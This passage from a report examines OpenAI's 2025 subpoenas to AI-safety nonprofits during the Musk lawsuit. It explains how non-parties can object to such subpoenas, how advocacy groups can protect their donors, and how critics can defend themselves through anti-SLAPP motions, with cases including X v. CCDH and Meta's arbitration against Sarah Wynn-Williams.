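OpenAI's request to Encode for "all" documents about SB 53 drew the most criticism. Kwon replied that lawyers usually start with broad wording and then narrow it by negotiation, and that critics were ignoring the rest of the subpoena, which he said was plainly about Musk. Lawyers do often work this way, but his argument would be stronger if OpenAI had then narrowed the request. Encode's lawyers objected in writing, and Calvin says OpenAI never replied. Kwon described civil exchanges in which Encode's lawyers denied having some of the material and refused to answer other requests. Both accounts could be true if those exchanges took place before OpenAI stopped replying.

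Kwon also published the subpoena to Johnston, which did not mention SB 53, as evidence that the bill was not OpenAI's target. This helps explain the Midas subpoenas but not the one to Encode, which covered documents about the bill whether or not they concerned Musk. OpenAI reportedly also asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology about two other California bills, SB 1047 and AB 501, the second of which might have blocked the conversion.

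Kwon also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only offered "comments for harmonization with other standards". Calvin says the proposal in the company's letter to Newsom would have gutted the bill. They disagree partly about what counts as opposition. As evidence of good faith, Kwon noted that OpenAI had been among the first to sign the EU code and had let American and British government institutes test its models. But under the letter's proposal, commitments like these would have counted as compliance with SB 53, so OpenAI would have been one of the main beneficiaries. The EU code imposes real duties, and a company can sincerely want to avoid duplicate reporting. Still, a bill's supporters would reasonably consider it opposition to propose exempting the largest companies from its main requirements.

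### Reaction inside OpenAI

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded publicly on the day Calvin published his thread. Writing in a personal capacity, he said that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his whole career by saying so. He agreed that Musk was "certainly out to get us" and thought OpenAI should take part in debates about AI law. But he said there was plenty of public material to fight Musk with, and that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

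Achiam warned that companies come to misuse power through many small, borderline choices that nobody challenges, and said he meant his post as such a challenge. He did not say that the subpoenas were unlawful or that anyone had meant to frighten the recipients.

He compared the episode with the 2024 dispute over exit agreements, which he considered OpenAI's most significant crisis, and called Daniel Kokotajlo's stand "genuinely heroic". The company apologised within days and changed its terms in 2024, but did neither in 2025. When Fortune asked for comment, OpenAI referred it to Kwon's defence of the subpoenas.

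Former insiders were also critical. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, suspected that almost nobody at the company knew about the subpoenas. Helen Toner, a former board member, praised some of OpenAI's safety work but objected to "dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in its policy work.

Lee suggested a less sinister explanation, that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. Company leaders do not read every document an outside firm drafts, and a firm defending a case worth billions of dollars has little reason to hold back. If that happened, Kwon could have said so and withdrawn the broadest requests, but he published and defended them instead. He may not have approved them in August, but by October OpenAI's leadership had taken responsibility for them.

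### Objections, the close of discovery and the trial

Encode told OpenAI that it was not funded by Musk and refused to hand over any documents. Johnston's lawyers advised him that he did not have to produce everything, and as of October he had not. The other five groups have not said publicly what, if anything, they supplied. No court is known to have ruled on whether any of the seven had to comply.

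On 10 October Kwon wrote, "Discovery is now closed, and that's that." He added that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered. The Future of Life Institute had received its subpoena only eight days earlier, which left hardly any time for the negotiation that Kwon described as normal. Its president, Max Tegmark, had already received a personal subpoena in August.

OpenAI has not publicly produced evidence that Musk funded or directed any of the seven groups' campaigns against it. Musk did make a well-known $10 million donation to the Future of Life Institute in 2015 for AI safety research. The donation was a fair reason to ask the institute about him, but it does not show that he was behind its positions ten years later.

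The lack of evidence about the other groups counts somewhat against OpenAI's theory, because the company could also demand records from Musk himself. But it is not conclusive, since at least two of the groups withheld much or all of what OpenAI wanted.

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware decided not to oppose it. Johnston had suspected that the company wanted to overwhelm its critics with paperwork during the last weeks of that review. The dates are consistent with his suspicion, but also with a legal team hurrying to collect evidence before a deadline.

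In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers rejected requests by OpenAI and Microsoft to dismiss Musk's claims, and OpenAI again called the suit part of a "pattern of harassment", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). Musk wanted up to $134 billion from the two companies. The jury had to decide whether Sam Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had lied about keeping OpenAI a nonprofit when Musk gave it money, according to Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk’s Ketamine Use Can’t Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial*. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026) also required the jury to decide whether Musk had sued in time.

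The bid that the magistrate had put off limits in August 2025 came up again at the trial. On 30 April 2026, Musk's lawyers opened the door to evidence about it by failing to object to a document during his cross-examination, according to *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* (Atkins, 2026). The next day, the judge criticised one of those lawyers for eliciting "waste of time" testimony about the bid, according to *Don't 'Throw' Young Attys Under Bus, Judge Warns Musk Atty* (Atkins, 2026).

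The questions for the jury did not concern the nonprofits, so a verdict for either side would not show whether OpenAI had misused its subpoenas or whether its critics had been working for Musk.

As of early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor any other AI developer was known to have since sent a similar round of subpoenas to outside critics. But such demands can easily stay hidden. The public learned of the 2025 subpoenas mainly because the recipients chose to talk about them, and a small group that fears losing its insurance or its confidential sources might keep quiet.

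## Answering a subpoena: objections, privilege and cost

Encode objected in writing to OpenAI's subpoenas and handed over nothing, and no judge is known to have ruled on the matter. Under Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a company's lawyer can sign and send a subpoena without asking a judge. A non-party, meaning a person or group that is neither suing nor being sued, has about two weeks to object by letter. If it does, the company must go to court if it still wants the documents.

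### The first few days

The recipient must first make sure nobody deletes anything the subpoena covers. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Rule 45 Subpoenas to Non-Parties, Second Edition* (2021), a guide by lawyers and judges, explains that non-parties usually have no duty to keep documents before a subpoena arrives, even if a litigant has asked them to in writing. Once it arrives, destroying requested material can lead to a fine for contempt of court. A small group should therefore turn off automatic deletion, including disappearing messages on staff members' own phones.

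A lawyer should then check that the subpoena is valid. The text of Rule 45 in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Amendments to Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (2013) sets these conditions, among others:

- an adult who is not a party to the lawsuit must deliver a copy to the named person;
- the company must first send a copy to the other parties, so Musk's lawyers should have seen OpenAI's subpoenas before the nonprofits did;
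- the place for handing over documents must be within 100 miles of where the recipient lives, works or regularly does business in person;
- the recipient must have a reasonable time to comply.

Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project might have objected to the method of delivery, because he received his subpoenas by email. Courts disagree about whether subpoenas must be delivered in person. But this objection usually only causes a delay, since the company can deliver them again. The rule on delivery may also change. *Proposed Amendments to Rule 45(b) Subpoena Service* (2026), a February comment from the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, responded to a plan to amend it.

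The place of compliance matters more, because it determines which court hears a dispute. A dispute over Johnston's documents would normally have gone to a federal court in Oklahoma, where he lived, not to the California court handling Musk's lawsuit. The Oklahoma judge could have transferred it to California only if Johnston agreed or the circumstances were exceptional.

### Objecting within 14 days

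The recipient sends a written objection to the company's lawyer and does not file it in court. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Filing an objection or a notice of intent* explains that the company then has to ask a judge for an order if it wants to go further. Until a judge grants one, the recipient can keep the disputed documents. If the subpoena also demands testimony, a written objection is not enough, and the recipient must ask a judge to quash, or cancel, the subpoena.

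The objection is due 14 days after delivery or by the date for compliance, whichever comes first. For a subpoena that arrived on 19 August 2025, as Johnston's did, the timetable would look like this:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 19 August | The subpoena arrives, and the group stops deleting documents and looks for a lawyer |
| By Friday 22 August | The lawyer checks the compliance date and, if necessary, asks the company in writing for more time |
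| Friday 29 August | The safest last day to deliver objections, because Monday 1 September is a public holiday |
| Tuesday 2 September | The 14 days end |

The rule requires delivery "before" the deadline, so a cautious lawyer would deliver the objections before 2 September. If the subpoena demanded the documents by 26 August, the objections would have to arrive before then.

A recipient who misses the deadline usually loses the right to object. According to The Sedona Conference, judges sometimes excuse a missed deadline if the recipient is a non-party that acted in good faith, the subpoena was plainly too broad, and the lawyers on both sides were already talking.

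The Future of Life Institute received its subpoena around 2 October, so it had until about 16 October to object. But discovery had closed by 10 October. The institute could have argued that OpenAI had not given it reasonable time to comply, which is a ground for quashing a subpoena.

Objections usually concern privilege, relevance, or the burden and expense of complying, according to Potter Anderson's *The Basics of Responding to Third-Party Subpoenas in Federal Court*. They need to be specific, and a court may disregard a letter that calls every request "overly broad and unduly burdensome" without explaining why. For each request, the group should explain any objection, state whether it is withholding anything, and hand over whatever it does not object to. Some courts also expect the group to raise all its objections at once.

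A group that claims a privilege must describe the documents it is withholding in enough detail for the other side to assess the claim. For an advocacy group, an ordinary list of senders and recipients could reveal the contacts it wants to protect. The description does not have to reveal privileged information, so the group can propose describing the documents by category, such as "messages with former AI company employees about SB 53".

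The two sides then usually negotiate. They may agree to limit the request to a shorter period, fewer people's files or particular search terms. A group that had never received money from Musk could offer to say so in a signed statement if the company dropped its other requests.

If the group and the company can't agree, the group can wait for the company to file a motion to compel, which asks a judge to order compliance. Waiting costs little, but Rule 45 sets no deadline for that motion, so the group might have to keep its files for months. The Sedona Conference suggests telling the company the date after which the group will stop keeping them. The group can instead file a motion to quash, which costs much more but can end the uncertainty. The judge must quash or narrow the subpoena if complying would impose an undue burden or reveal privileged information.

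### Relevance and proportionality

Under Rule 26, a discovery demand must be proportionate and seek information relevant to a claim or defence in the lawsuit. To assess proportionality, a judge considers the importance of the issues, the amount of money at stake, who already has access to the information, each side's resources, how much the documents would help resolve the case, and whether the burden of producing them outweighs the benefit.

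Some of these factors favoured OpenAI, since even an expensive search could be small compared with the $134 billion that Musk wanted. But OpenAI could get Musk's messages and payment records from Musk, and Encode had only three full-time employees. Relevance was the bigger problem, because the size of a lawsuit does not make a group's files on an unrelated bill relevant.

A judge can also issue a protective order, which restricts who may see the documents and what they may do with them. For example, the judge might let OpenAI's outside lawyers read a donor list but not share it with the company's lobbyists. Such an order works well for commercial secrets, but it is less reassuring for a former OpenAI employee who spoke to Encode in confidence, because the people reading the messages would still work for OpenAI.

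### The associational privilege

Advocacy groups can also invoke the First Amendment's associational privilege, which protects them against forced disclosure of their members, donors or internal strategy. The privilege comes from *NAACP v. Alabama*. In 1956 Alabama sued to stop the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, from operating in the state, and a judge ordered it to hand over its membership lists. The NAACP refused, and the court fined it $100,000. The organisation showed that members had lost jobs and faced threats after their names became public, and in 1958 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that it did not have to hand over the lists.

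The court extended this protection in 2021 in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*. California had required charities to give the state the names of their largest donors. The court struck down the requirement for all charities, including those whose donors had received no threats, because the state was collecting far more information than it needed to catch fraud. California had promised to keep the names confidential, but it had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of the donor forms online.

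*Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010) is more useful against a subpoena in a lawsuit between other people. It comes from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. Two same-sex couples were challenging California's ban on same-sex marriage, which voters had approved, and demanded the internal messages of the campaign for the ban. The court refused to make the campaign hand them over. It used a two-step test:

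1. The group must show that disclosure would probably lead to harassment, a loss of members, or other consequences that objectively suggest a chilling effect.
2. The side that wants the documents must then show that its need outweighs this harm. The information must be highly relevant, which is a stricter standard than Rule 26 sets, and unavailable elsewhere. The request must also be carefully tailored to avoid unnecessary interference with the group's work.

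The first step requires only a little evidence. The campaign relied on statements from its organisers that disclosure would change how they communicated. The judges thought these statements lacked detail but accepted them. An AI policy group could offer a sworn statement, without giving names, that former AI company employees had spoken to it only in confidence. It would help if some of them had said they would stop talking to the group if their messages reached their old employer.

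The Ninth Circuit limited the privilege to private messages about strategy among a campaign's core group, which excludes what the campaign told voters. Later in the same case, the trial court ordered two groups that had opposed the ban, the ACLU of Northern California and Equality California, to produce some of their campaign documents. Encode's internal discussions about SB 53 would therefore be easier to protect than its emails to a wide coalition.

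### When a private company makes the demand

The First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, so OpenAI could not itself violate Encode's First Amendment rights by asking for a donor list. But a company needs a court's power to force anyone to answer, and a judge who orders disclosure acts for the government. *Perry* applied the privilege to discovery on this basis. The judges quoted the Tenth Circuit's 1987 decision in *Grandbouche v. Clancy* that the privilege applies "even if all of the litigants are private entities". The Tenth Circuit is the appeals court that covers Oklahoma, where Johnston lives, so the decision would have helped him if OpenAI had taken him to court there.

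A private demand differs from a government one because a company that has been sued has a right to gather evidence for its defence, which a regulator on a fishing expedition lacks. Michael Page, though a critic of the subpoenas, accepted in remarks that thezvi reproduced that OpenAI was entitled to information from outsiders about Musk's alleged harassment if its requests were well founded and narrow. But he wrote that nobody has a general right to know who funds their critics.

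In April 2026 the Supreme Court ruled on a subpoena that New Jersey's attorney general had sent to First Choice Women's Resource Centers while investigating it. First Choice is a religious nonprofit that counsels pregnant women and does not provide abortions or refer women for them. The subpoena had 28 categories and asked for the name, address, phone number and employer of every donor except those who had given through one particular webpage. First Choice sued in federal court, but two lower courts held that it had not yet been injured because no state judge had ordered it to comply.

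The justices unanimously disagreed, holding that a demand for donors' names burdens a group's rights as soon as it arrives and "for as long as it remains outstanding", according to Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Reinforces Donor Privacy Protections Permitting Immediate Federal Court Challenge* (2026). The state's promise of confidentiality did not remove the injury, because officials can leak information and hackers can steal it. The exemption for donors who used the one webpage did not remove it either. At the hearing, Justice Elena Kagan had doubted that an ordinary person would be reassured to hear that a court still had to approve the demand.

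First Choice won the right to bring its case in federal court. The justices did not decide whether the subpoena itself was lawful, according to King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women’s Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026). The U.S. Supreme Court's judgment in *First Choice Women’s Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026) sent the case back to the appeals court. In June, First Choice asked the trial court to block the subpoena, according to Bloomberg Government's *NJ Pregnancy Center Renews Subpoena Fight Post SCOTUS Ruling* (2026). As of early December 2026, there was no known decision on that request.

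The ruling does not directly help a group that receives a subpoena from an AI company. First Choice sued under a civil rights statute that applies to people acting for a state, and Rule 45 already lets the recipient of a private subpoena go to a federal judge immediately. The ruling's reasoning could still help with the first step of the *Perry* test, because it makes it harder for a company to argue that a subpoena has no chilling effect until a judge orders disclosure.

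### Donors and lobbying files in other disputes

Musk's own company, X Corp., provides the closest example of a private demand for donors' names. X sued Media Matters, a liberal nonprofit that monitors the press, in Texas in November 2023 over a report that advertisements on the platform had appeared next to pro-Nazi posts. X demanded information about the group's donors, and the trial judge ordered Media Matters to provide it. In October 2024 a federal appeals court put the order on hold because the demand was probably disproportionate. Non-parties have more protection from discovery than defendants like Media Matters, so a group outside the case should usually have a stronger argument against such a demand.

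*Boe et al v. Marshall et al* (2022), in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama, is a more useful comparison for OpenAI's request about SB 53. The federal government had joined a lawsuit against an Alabama law restricting medical treatment for transgender minors. It subpoenaed two conservative nonprofits, Eagle Forum of Alabama and Southeast Law Institute, to find out whether they had helped to write the law. It asked for 11 categories of documents, including draft bills, minutes, polling, and messages to legislators and other organisations.

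Judge Liles Burke quashed both subpoenas. The lawsuit was about whether the law was constitutional, and he thought the nonprofits' files would reveal little or nothing about that. Volunteers and an unpaid lawyer would have had to read thousands of documents to comply. Because the requests failed under Rule 26, he did not need to decide whether the associational privilege applied.

A week before the hearing, the government narrowed its request to the medical studies mentioned in the law. Burke treated this late narrowing as a sign that the original subpoenas had been too broad. This weakens Jason Kwon's defence of OpenAI's broad wording as a starting point for negotiation, because a judge may hold the original wording against a company that waits too long to narrow it. Burke left the government free to send a much narrower subpoena, so even a recipient who clearly wins may face another request.

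Groups that usually disagree politically share this concern. The Heritage Foundation (2022), a conservative think tank, urged courts to quash broad demands on membership organisations and punish the lawyers responsible. The ACLU filed a brief in the First Choice case about the chilling effect of subpoenas.

### The nine requests to Encode

Kwon published OpenAI's nine requests in October 2025. They covered both Encode and "You", which apparently meant Nathan Calvin, so the request about donations, for example, included gifts to him personally. OpenAI's best argument for most of the requests rested on its counterclaims that Musk had harassed it and made a sham bid. The narrower versions below are guesses at what a judge might have ordered or the parties might have negotiated.

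| What OpenAI asked for | Best case for relevance | Best objection | Likely narrower version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Any involvement by Musk in founding Encode | Musk may have created a critic | Musk can supply the same documents | Documents showing that Musk or his agents helped found it |
| 2. Coordination with Musk, the Future of Life Institute, Meta or Mark Zuckerberg on advocacy about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Joint action could be part of the alleged harassment | Exposes strategy shared with another nonprofit | Coordination with Musk or his agents |
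| 3. Messages with the same people about OpenAI or the lawsuit, and all documents referring to them | Messages are the best evidence of coordination | Includes Encode's private discussion of those messages | The messages with Musk or his agents |
| 4. Actual or possible donations, loans or investments from Musk | Payments would support the claim that he was behind the critics | Musk has the payment records | Money that Musk or his companies gave or offered |
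| 5. All funders, with amounts and dates | Musk could have paid through someone else | Names every donor, most of whom have no link to the case | A sworn statement about money from Musk, including any that Encode knows came through others |
| 6. All documents on OpenAI's governance or structure, and possible changes to it | Might show that Musk shaped Encode's campaign | Covers most of Encode's work on the restructuring | Messages with Musk or his agents about the restructuring |
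| 7. All documents on SB 53 or its possible effect on OpenAI | Musk might have used the bill against a competitor | The bill is not at issue in the lawsuit, and the files reveal lobbying and confidential sources | Messages with Musk or his agents about the bill, or nothing |
| 8. Any involvement by Musk in an open letter to OpenAI | The letter could be part of the alleged campaign | Musk can supply the same documents | Messages with Musk or his agents about the letter |
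| 9. All documents on the February 2025 bid, or any other bid for OpenAI | OpenAI calls the bid a sham | Includes Encode's own comments on a public event | Messages with the bidders before the bid |

Requests 1, 4 and 8 are the easiest for OpenAI to defend, because each concerns Musk alone. Even thezvi, who called the subpoenas an act of paranoia, did not blame OpenAI for asking about donations from Musk. Encode could answer these requests cheaply, since Calvin says it had no contact with Musk. The same is true of the parts of requests 2 and 3 that concern Musk.

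OpenAI had a weaker case for including Meta, and the magistrate's order of 29 August would have made requests 2, 3 and 9 harder to defend.

The demand for all funders would have taken little work to answer. OpenAI asked only for documents "sufficient to show" the sources of money, so a single spreadsheet might have been enough. The strong objection is privacy. OpenAI wanted to find any money that Musk had passed through other people, which is a real possibility in politics. But answering the request would have meant naming every donor to find one, and OpenAI has not publicly given any specific reason to suspect that he was among them. The request would probably have failed the second step of the *Perry* test because it was not carefully tailored.

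The request for "all documents" about governance could cover nearly every draft, meeting note and message from Encode's campaign on the restructuring. OpenAI already had its own governance records. It could have learned from Encode's files who its critics were talking to, but the files were relevant to the lawsuit only if Musk was one of those people.

OpenAI had the least justification for request 7. The second half of the request asked about Musk, and a litigant may ask whether an opponent is secretly directing a lobbying campaign. But the first half covered every document on the bill, whether or not it involved Musk. Encode's discussions with legislators about whistleblower protection could not help a jury decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises to Musk. Burke's reasoning in the Alabama case fits this request closely. However, his decision does not bind other courts, and the federal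 government had no counterclaim about harassment in that case.

### Who pays

Rule 45 gives a non-party two ways to recover money. One is a penalty, which a judge must impose on a company or lawyer who fails to take reasonable steps to avoid an undue burden. It can include the recipient's lost earnings and legal fees, and the recipient does not have to prove bad faith. But The Sedona Conference warns that a broad subpoena does not automatically lead to a penalty, and judges have declined to impose one where the company tried in good faith to narrow its demands. Calvin's claim that OpenAI never replied to Encode's objection would therefore matter, as would Kwon's claim that the lawyers' exchanges were civil.

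After Burke's ruling, the two Alabama nonprofits asked the court for compensation and punitive sanctions. Eagle Forum of Alabama and Southeast Law Institute (2022) called the government's abuse of the subpoena process "particularly egregious". They already had free lawyers, but a group that pays by the hour might hesitate to file another motion that it might lose.

The other way applies when a judge orders a non-party to produce documents over its objection. The judge must then protect the non-party from "significant expense", usually by making the company pay some or all of the cost. In a 2013 case involving Legal Voice, a women's rights nonprofit, the Ninth Circuit readily treated $20,000 as significant. Judges often consider whether the non-party has an interest in the outcome and whether it can afford the cost, too. OpenAI could have argued that Encode had chosen to get involved by filing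 a brief.

This protection is limited. A group that hands over documents voluntarily may not be reimbursed, and one that wants reimbursement should say so early. The Sedona Conference describes a non-party that sought more than $450,000 but had not clearly warned the other side until the work was under way or finished. Judges generally refuse to make the other side pay for the cost of fighting the subpoena, and many also exclude the cost of checking documents for privilege. That check would be especially slow for Calvin, because he is a lawyer and some of his messages contain confidential legal advice.

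Express Scripts, which was not a party to a lawsuit over EpiPens, reported spending more than $20,000 on objections, negotiations and an initial production of documents. It expected a further search to cost between $75,000 and $250,000. In a 2018 ruling, the judge ordered the search and made the party seeking the documents pay half of the reasonable cost. A small nonprofit has far fewer records than a company as large as Express Scripts, but it has to pay for the same kinds of work.

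Suppose that a group of three people has 20,000 documents that mention OpenAI's structure or SB 53. A lawyer charges $400 an hour and can check 50 documents an hour. These figures are invented, but they are realistic for broad requests:

| Stage | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Written objections and negotiation | 20 | $8,000 |
| Opposing a motion to compel | 60 | $24,000 |
| Checking 20,000 documents | 400 | $160,000 |

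If the company gives up after the objections, the group has spent $8,000. If the company goes to court and loses, the group has spent $32,000, which it gets back only if the judge penalises the company. If the judge orders full production and splits the cost of the document check equally, the group pays $112,000 in total. Using reviewers at $60 an hour would cut the cost of the check from $160,000 to $24,000, but the group would still spend $32,000 on resisting, which is more than two-fifths of The Midas Project's annual income.

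Narrowing the requests saves far more money than using cheaper labour. If the company asked only about Musk, a search for his name and his agents' names might find 200 documents, which the lawyer could check in four hours for $1,600. Broad requests cost the company hardly more than narrow ones, since its lawyers can send almost the same text to several groups. It therefore has little financial reason to start with narrow ones unless it expects a judge to penalise it.

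Even with free lawyers, staff still have to find the documents and explain them. If they checked the 20,000 documents themselves at the same speed, one of the three staff would be busy for ten weeks. A subpoena could have taken Calvin away from work on SB 53 in the weeks before its final amendments, even if no judge would have enforced it.

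## Defending a lawsuit over criticism

A subpoena can take up a critic's time and money, but a lawsuit can also end in damages or an order to stop speaking. In the best-documented disputes between AI developers and their safety critics, the companies used exit terms, dismissals and subpoenas. The closest precedents for a lawsuit are X Corp.'s case against the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) and Meta's arbitration against Sarah Wynn-Williams. Both involve social media companies with ties to AI (Meta trains AI models, and xAI bought X in 2025), but neither dispute is about AI safety.

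### The claims a company can bring

| Claim | What the company must generally prove | Does truth defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation | The critic told others something false about the company, was at fault in doing so, and harmed its reputation | Yes |
| Breach of contract | The critic broke a valid contract and caused a loss | No |
| Trade-secret theft | The critic wrongfully obtained, used or revealed a trade secret | No |
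| Interference with business | The critic knew about a business relationship and deliberately disrupted it, usually by wrongful means | Usually |

A company that can't show a criticism is false therefore has a reason to look for a contract the critic may have broken. Former employees may have signed non-disparagement clauses. Outside researchers have often accepted a website's terms of service, which may forbid the methods they used to collect their evidence.

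### Actual malice

Defamation is hard for a well-known company to prove in the United States. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court ruled that a public official must show "actual malice", and it later extended the rule to public figures. Actual malice means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is true, and has nothing to do with spite. The plaintiff must prove it with clear and convincing evidence. Recklessness requires that the speaker had serious doubts about the statement, so careless research is not enough.

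Suppose an advocacy group reports that a developer released a model without testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer did run the test, but two former employees had told the group otherwise. If the group believed them, the developer would probably lose a lawsuit over the report. It would have a much better case if it had sent the group the test results before publication and the group had ignored them.

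A leading AI developer is almost certainly a public figure in a debate about AI safety, but one of its junior engineers probably is not. In most states, a private person suing for defamation has to prove only negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. A group that accuses an engineer by name of skipping a test therefore takes a bigger legal risk than one that names only the company.

Courts also distinguish facts from opinions. Calling a launch "reckless" is usually a protected opinion if the critic sets out the facts behind it. *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984) gives independent testers some reassurance. A magazine had written that the sound of instruments from a pair of loudspeakers wandered "about the room", though the tester had heard it move along the wall between them. The Supreme Court held that this imprecise description did not amount to actual malice.

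### California's anti-SLAPP motion

A critic with a strong defence can still run out of money before trial. California's anti-SLAPP law, in force since 1993, lets the critic ask a judge to throw out a weak claim early:

1. **Filing the motion.** The critic has 60 days after receiving the complaint, though a judge can allow more time.
2. **The pause in discovery.** Filing the motion stops both sides from demanding evidence until the judge rules. The judge can allow specific requests for good reason.
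3. **Protected activity.** The critic must show that the claim arises from speech or petitioning on a public issue. Testimony to legislators and a public report on AI safety would normally qualify.
4. **Probability of success.** The company must then show that its claim is legally sound and that it has enough evidence to win if a jury believes that evidence. The judge doesn't decide which side's witnesses are more credible.
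5. **Legal fees.** If the company fails, the judge strikes the claim and must order the company to pay the critic's reasonable fees. A critic who loses pays the company's fees only if the motion was frivolous or meant to cause delay.

In state court, the side that loses the motion can appeal immediately. If the critic appeals, the claims covered by the motion are on hold until the appeal is over.

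The pause especially helps a critic sued by a company that is a public figure. The company needs evidence of what the critic believed, which is most likely to be in the critic's messages. During the pause, it can search them only if it persuades the judge that it has a good reason. This protects confidential sources, but it can also defeat an honest claim if the only proof of a deliberate lie is in the critic's files.

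The law does not protect everything a critic might write. In *FilmOn v. DoubleVerify* (2019), California's Supreme Court refused to protect confidential reports about the content of websites that a company had sold to advertisers. A firm that sells private safety assessments of AI models could also be denied protection, even if publishing the same findings would have been protected. A separate exemption removes protection from companies that make factual claims about a competitor's products to promote their own.

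### Federal court and other states

The motion is weaker in federal court. The Ninth Circuit has allowed it against state-law claims but not federal ones. The judge can rule without discovery if the critic argues that the complaint would fail legally even if every allegation in it were true. If the critic disputes the company's evidence, the company can usually conduct discovery first. In *Gopher Media v. Melone* (2025), the Ninth Circuit ended the right to appeal a denial of the motion immediately. The federal appeals courts that cover New York, Texas, Georgia and Washington, D.C. have refused to allow these motions at all.

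A company can influence which court hears the case by choosing which claims to bring. If the company and the critic are both based in California, a defamation claim alone would normally stay in state court. Adding a federal claim, such as trade-secret theft or computer hacking, lets the company sue in federal court.

About a quarter of US states had no anti-SLAPP law in 2025, and there is no federal one. Critics sued in those states can still ask a judge to dismiss a legally inadequate claim or, after discovery, to decide the case without a trial. But they normally pay their own lawyers even if they win.

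New York has a strong law to protect critics, but a critic may need to file a second lawsuit to benefit from it. The film studio Wayfarer sued The New York Times for defamation in federal court and lost. The newspaper then sued in state court to recover its legal fees. Bryant (2026), in *Justin Baldoni's Wayfarer Must Pay $170K in Damages*, reports that the studio must pay $171,000.

### X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate

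X sued CCDH in July 2023 over reports that hate speech and misinformation were spreading on its platform. According to Nayar, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, X's claims included breach of contract and violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking. X did not sue for defamation. It said CCDH had broken its terms of service by scraping, or automatically collecting, posts, and had used another organisation's login to reach a commercial database of posts. X wanted tens of millions of dollars for advertising it had lost after the reports came out.

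Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case on 25 March 2024. He used California's anti-SLAPP law to strike out the state-law claims and rejected the hacking claim under ordinary federal rules. In his view, X wanted compensation for damage to its reputation without having to prove defamation. The Knight Institute, a free speech centre at Columbia University, and other groups had filed a brief opposing this use of contract claims.

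The ruling is useful to AI researchers because they often study models through ordinary accounts, under terms that restrict testing. It does not make those terms unenforceable, so a developer could still close a researcher's account or sue over direct costs, such as repairing a server overloaded by the testing. Breyer objected to making a critic pay for what advertisers did after reading its report.

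X appealed. At the hearing on 30 September 2026, one appeals judge questioned X's claim for contract damages and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. Judges' questions don't reliably predict their decisions, and no ruling was known by early December. CCDH won at the first opportunity but was still defending itself more than three years after X sued.

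### Meta's arbitration against Sarah Wynn-Williams

A critic who has signed a non-disparagement clause is in a much weaker position. California's Supreme Court said in *Navellier v. Sletten* (2002) that someone who validly agrees not to speak has in effect given up anti-SLAPP protection if they break that agreement. California courts have also held that anti-SLAPP motions cannot be used against claims in arbitration.

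Wynn-Williams was Facebook's director of global public policy until the company dismissed her in 2017. Her severance agreement contained a non-disparagement clause and an arbitration clause. Meta says she agreed to arbitration when she accepted a $780,000 payout, as Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* reports. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a memoir that accuses Meta's leaders of misconduct, including sexual harassment. Meta called the book "riddled with false claims", according to ABC News' *Former executive sues Meta over attempts to 'silence' her memoir, 'Careless People'* (2026).

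According to Wynn-Williams's lawyers in Selendy Gay's *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Meta wrote to her publishers on 6 March 2025 and threatened them with a defamation suit. The next day it began an emergency arbitration based only on the severance agreement, so it did not have to prove that anything in the book was false. Wynn-Williams did not attend the hearing, and her lawyers say Meta had sent the notice to an email address she no longer used.

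On 12 March the emergency arbitrator ruled that Meta would suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" unless he intervened (Insurance Journal, 2025). He ordered Wynn-Williams to stop promoting the book, to stop its distribution as far as she could, and to retract earlier disparaging comments. He also barred her from making new ones, even if she believed them to be true (The Washington Times, 2025).

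The order did not bind her publisher, and the book became a bestseller. The order has mainly affected her public appearances. According to Selendy Gay, a second arbitrator warned her that she would breach it if she chose to appear at an event where she should know that the book would be on sale and that her presence would probably encourage sales. When her lawyers asked how this applied to the Hay Festival, a literary event in Wales, the arbitrator declined to say. She attended in May 2026 but sat on the panel in silence. Meta then asked for further sanctions, citing press reports that sales of the book had risen.

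In the arbitration, Meta is asking for $50,000 for each alleged breach of the severance agreement. News reports often mention this penalty, but the March 2025 order does not impose it. Ten breaches would cost her $500,000, nearly two-thirds of the payout. Meta also wants $1,500 for each alleged violation of the order, along with legal fees and her income from the events.

In June 2026 Wynn-Williams asked a federal court in California to cancel the order and stop the arbitration. Selendy Gay's *Meta Sued Over Surveillance and Gag Order Silencing Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2026) adds that she wants the court to declare the non-disparagement and arbitration clauses unenforceable. She makes three main arguments:

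- No court could have banned her from speaking before deciding whether her speech was unlawful, so an arbitrator could not do so either.
- A 2022 federal law lets people with sexual harassment disputes refuse arbitration that they agreed to before the dispute arose.
- Meta said publicly in 2018 that it would stop forcing harassment claims into arbitration, and in 2022 that it did not enforce non-disparagement clauses to stop people discussing unlawful conduct at work.

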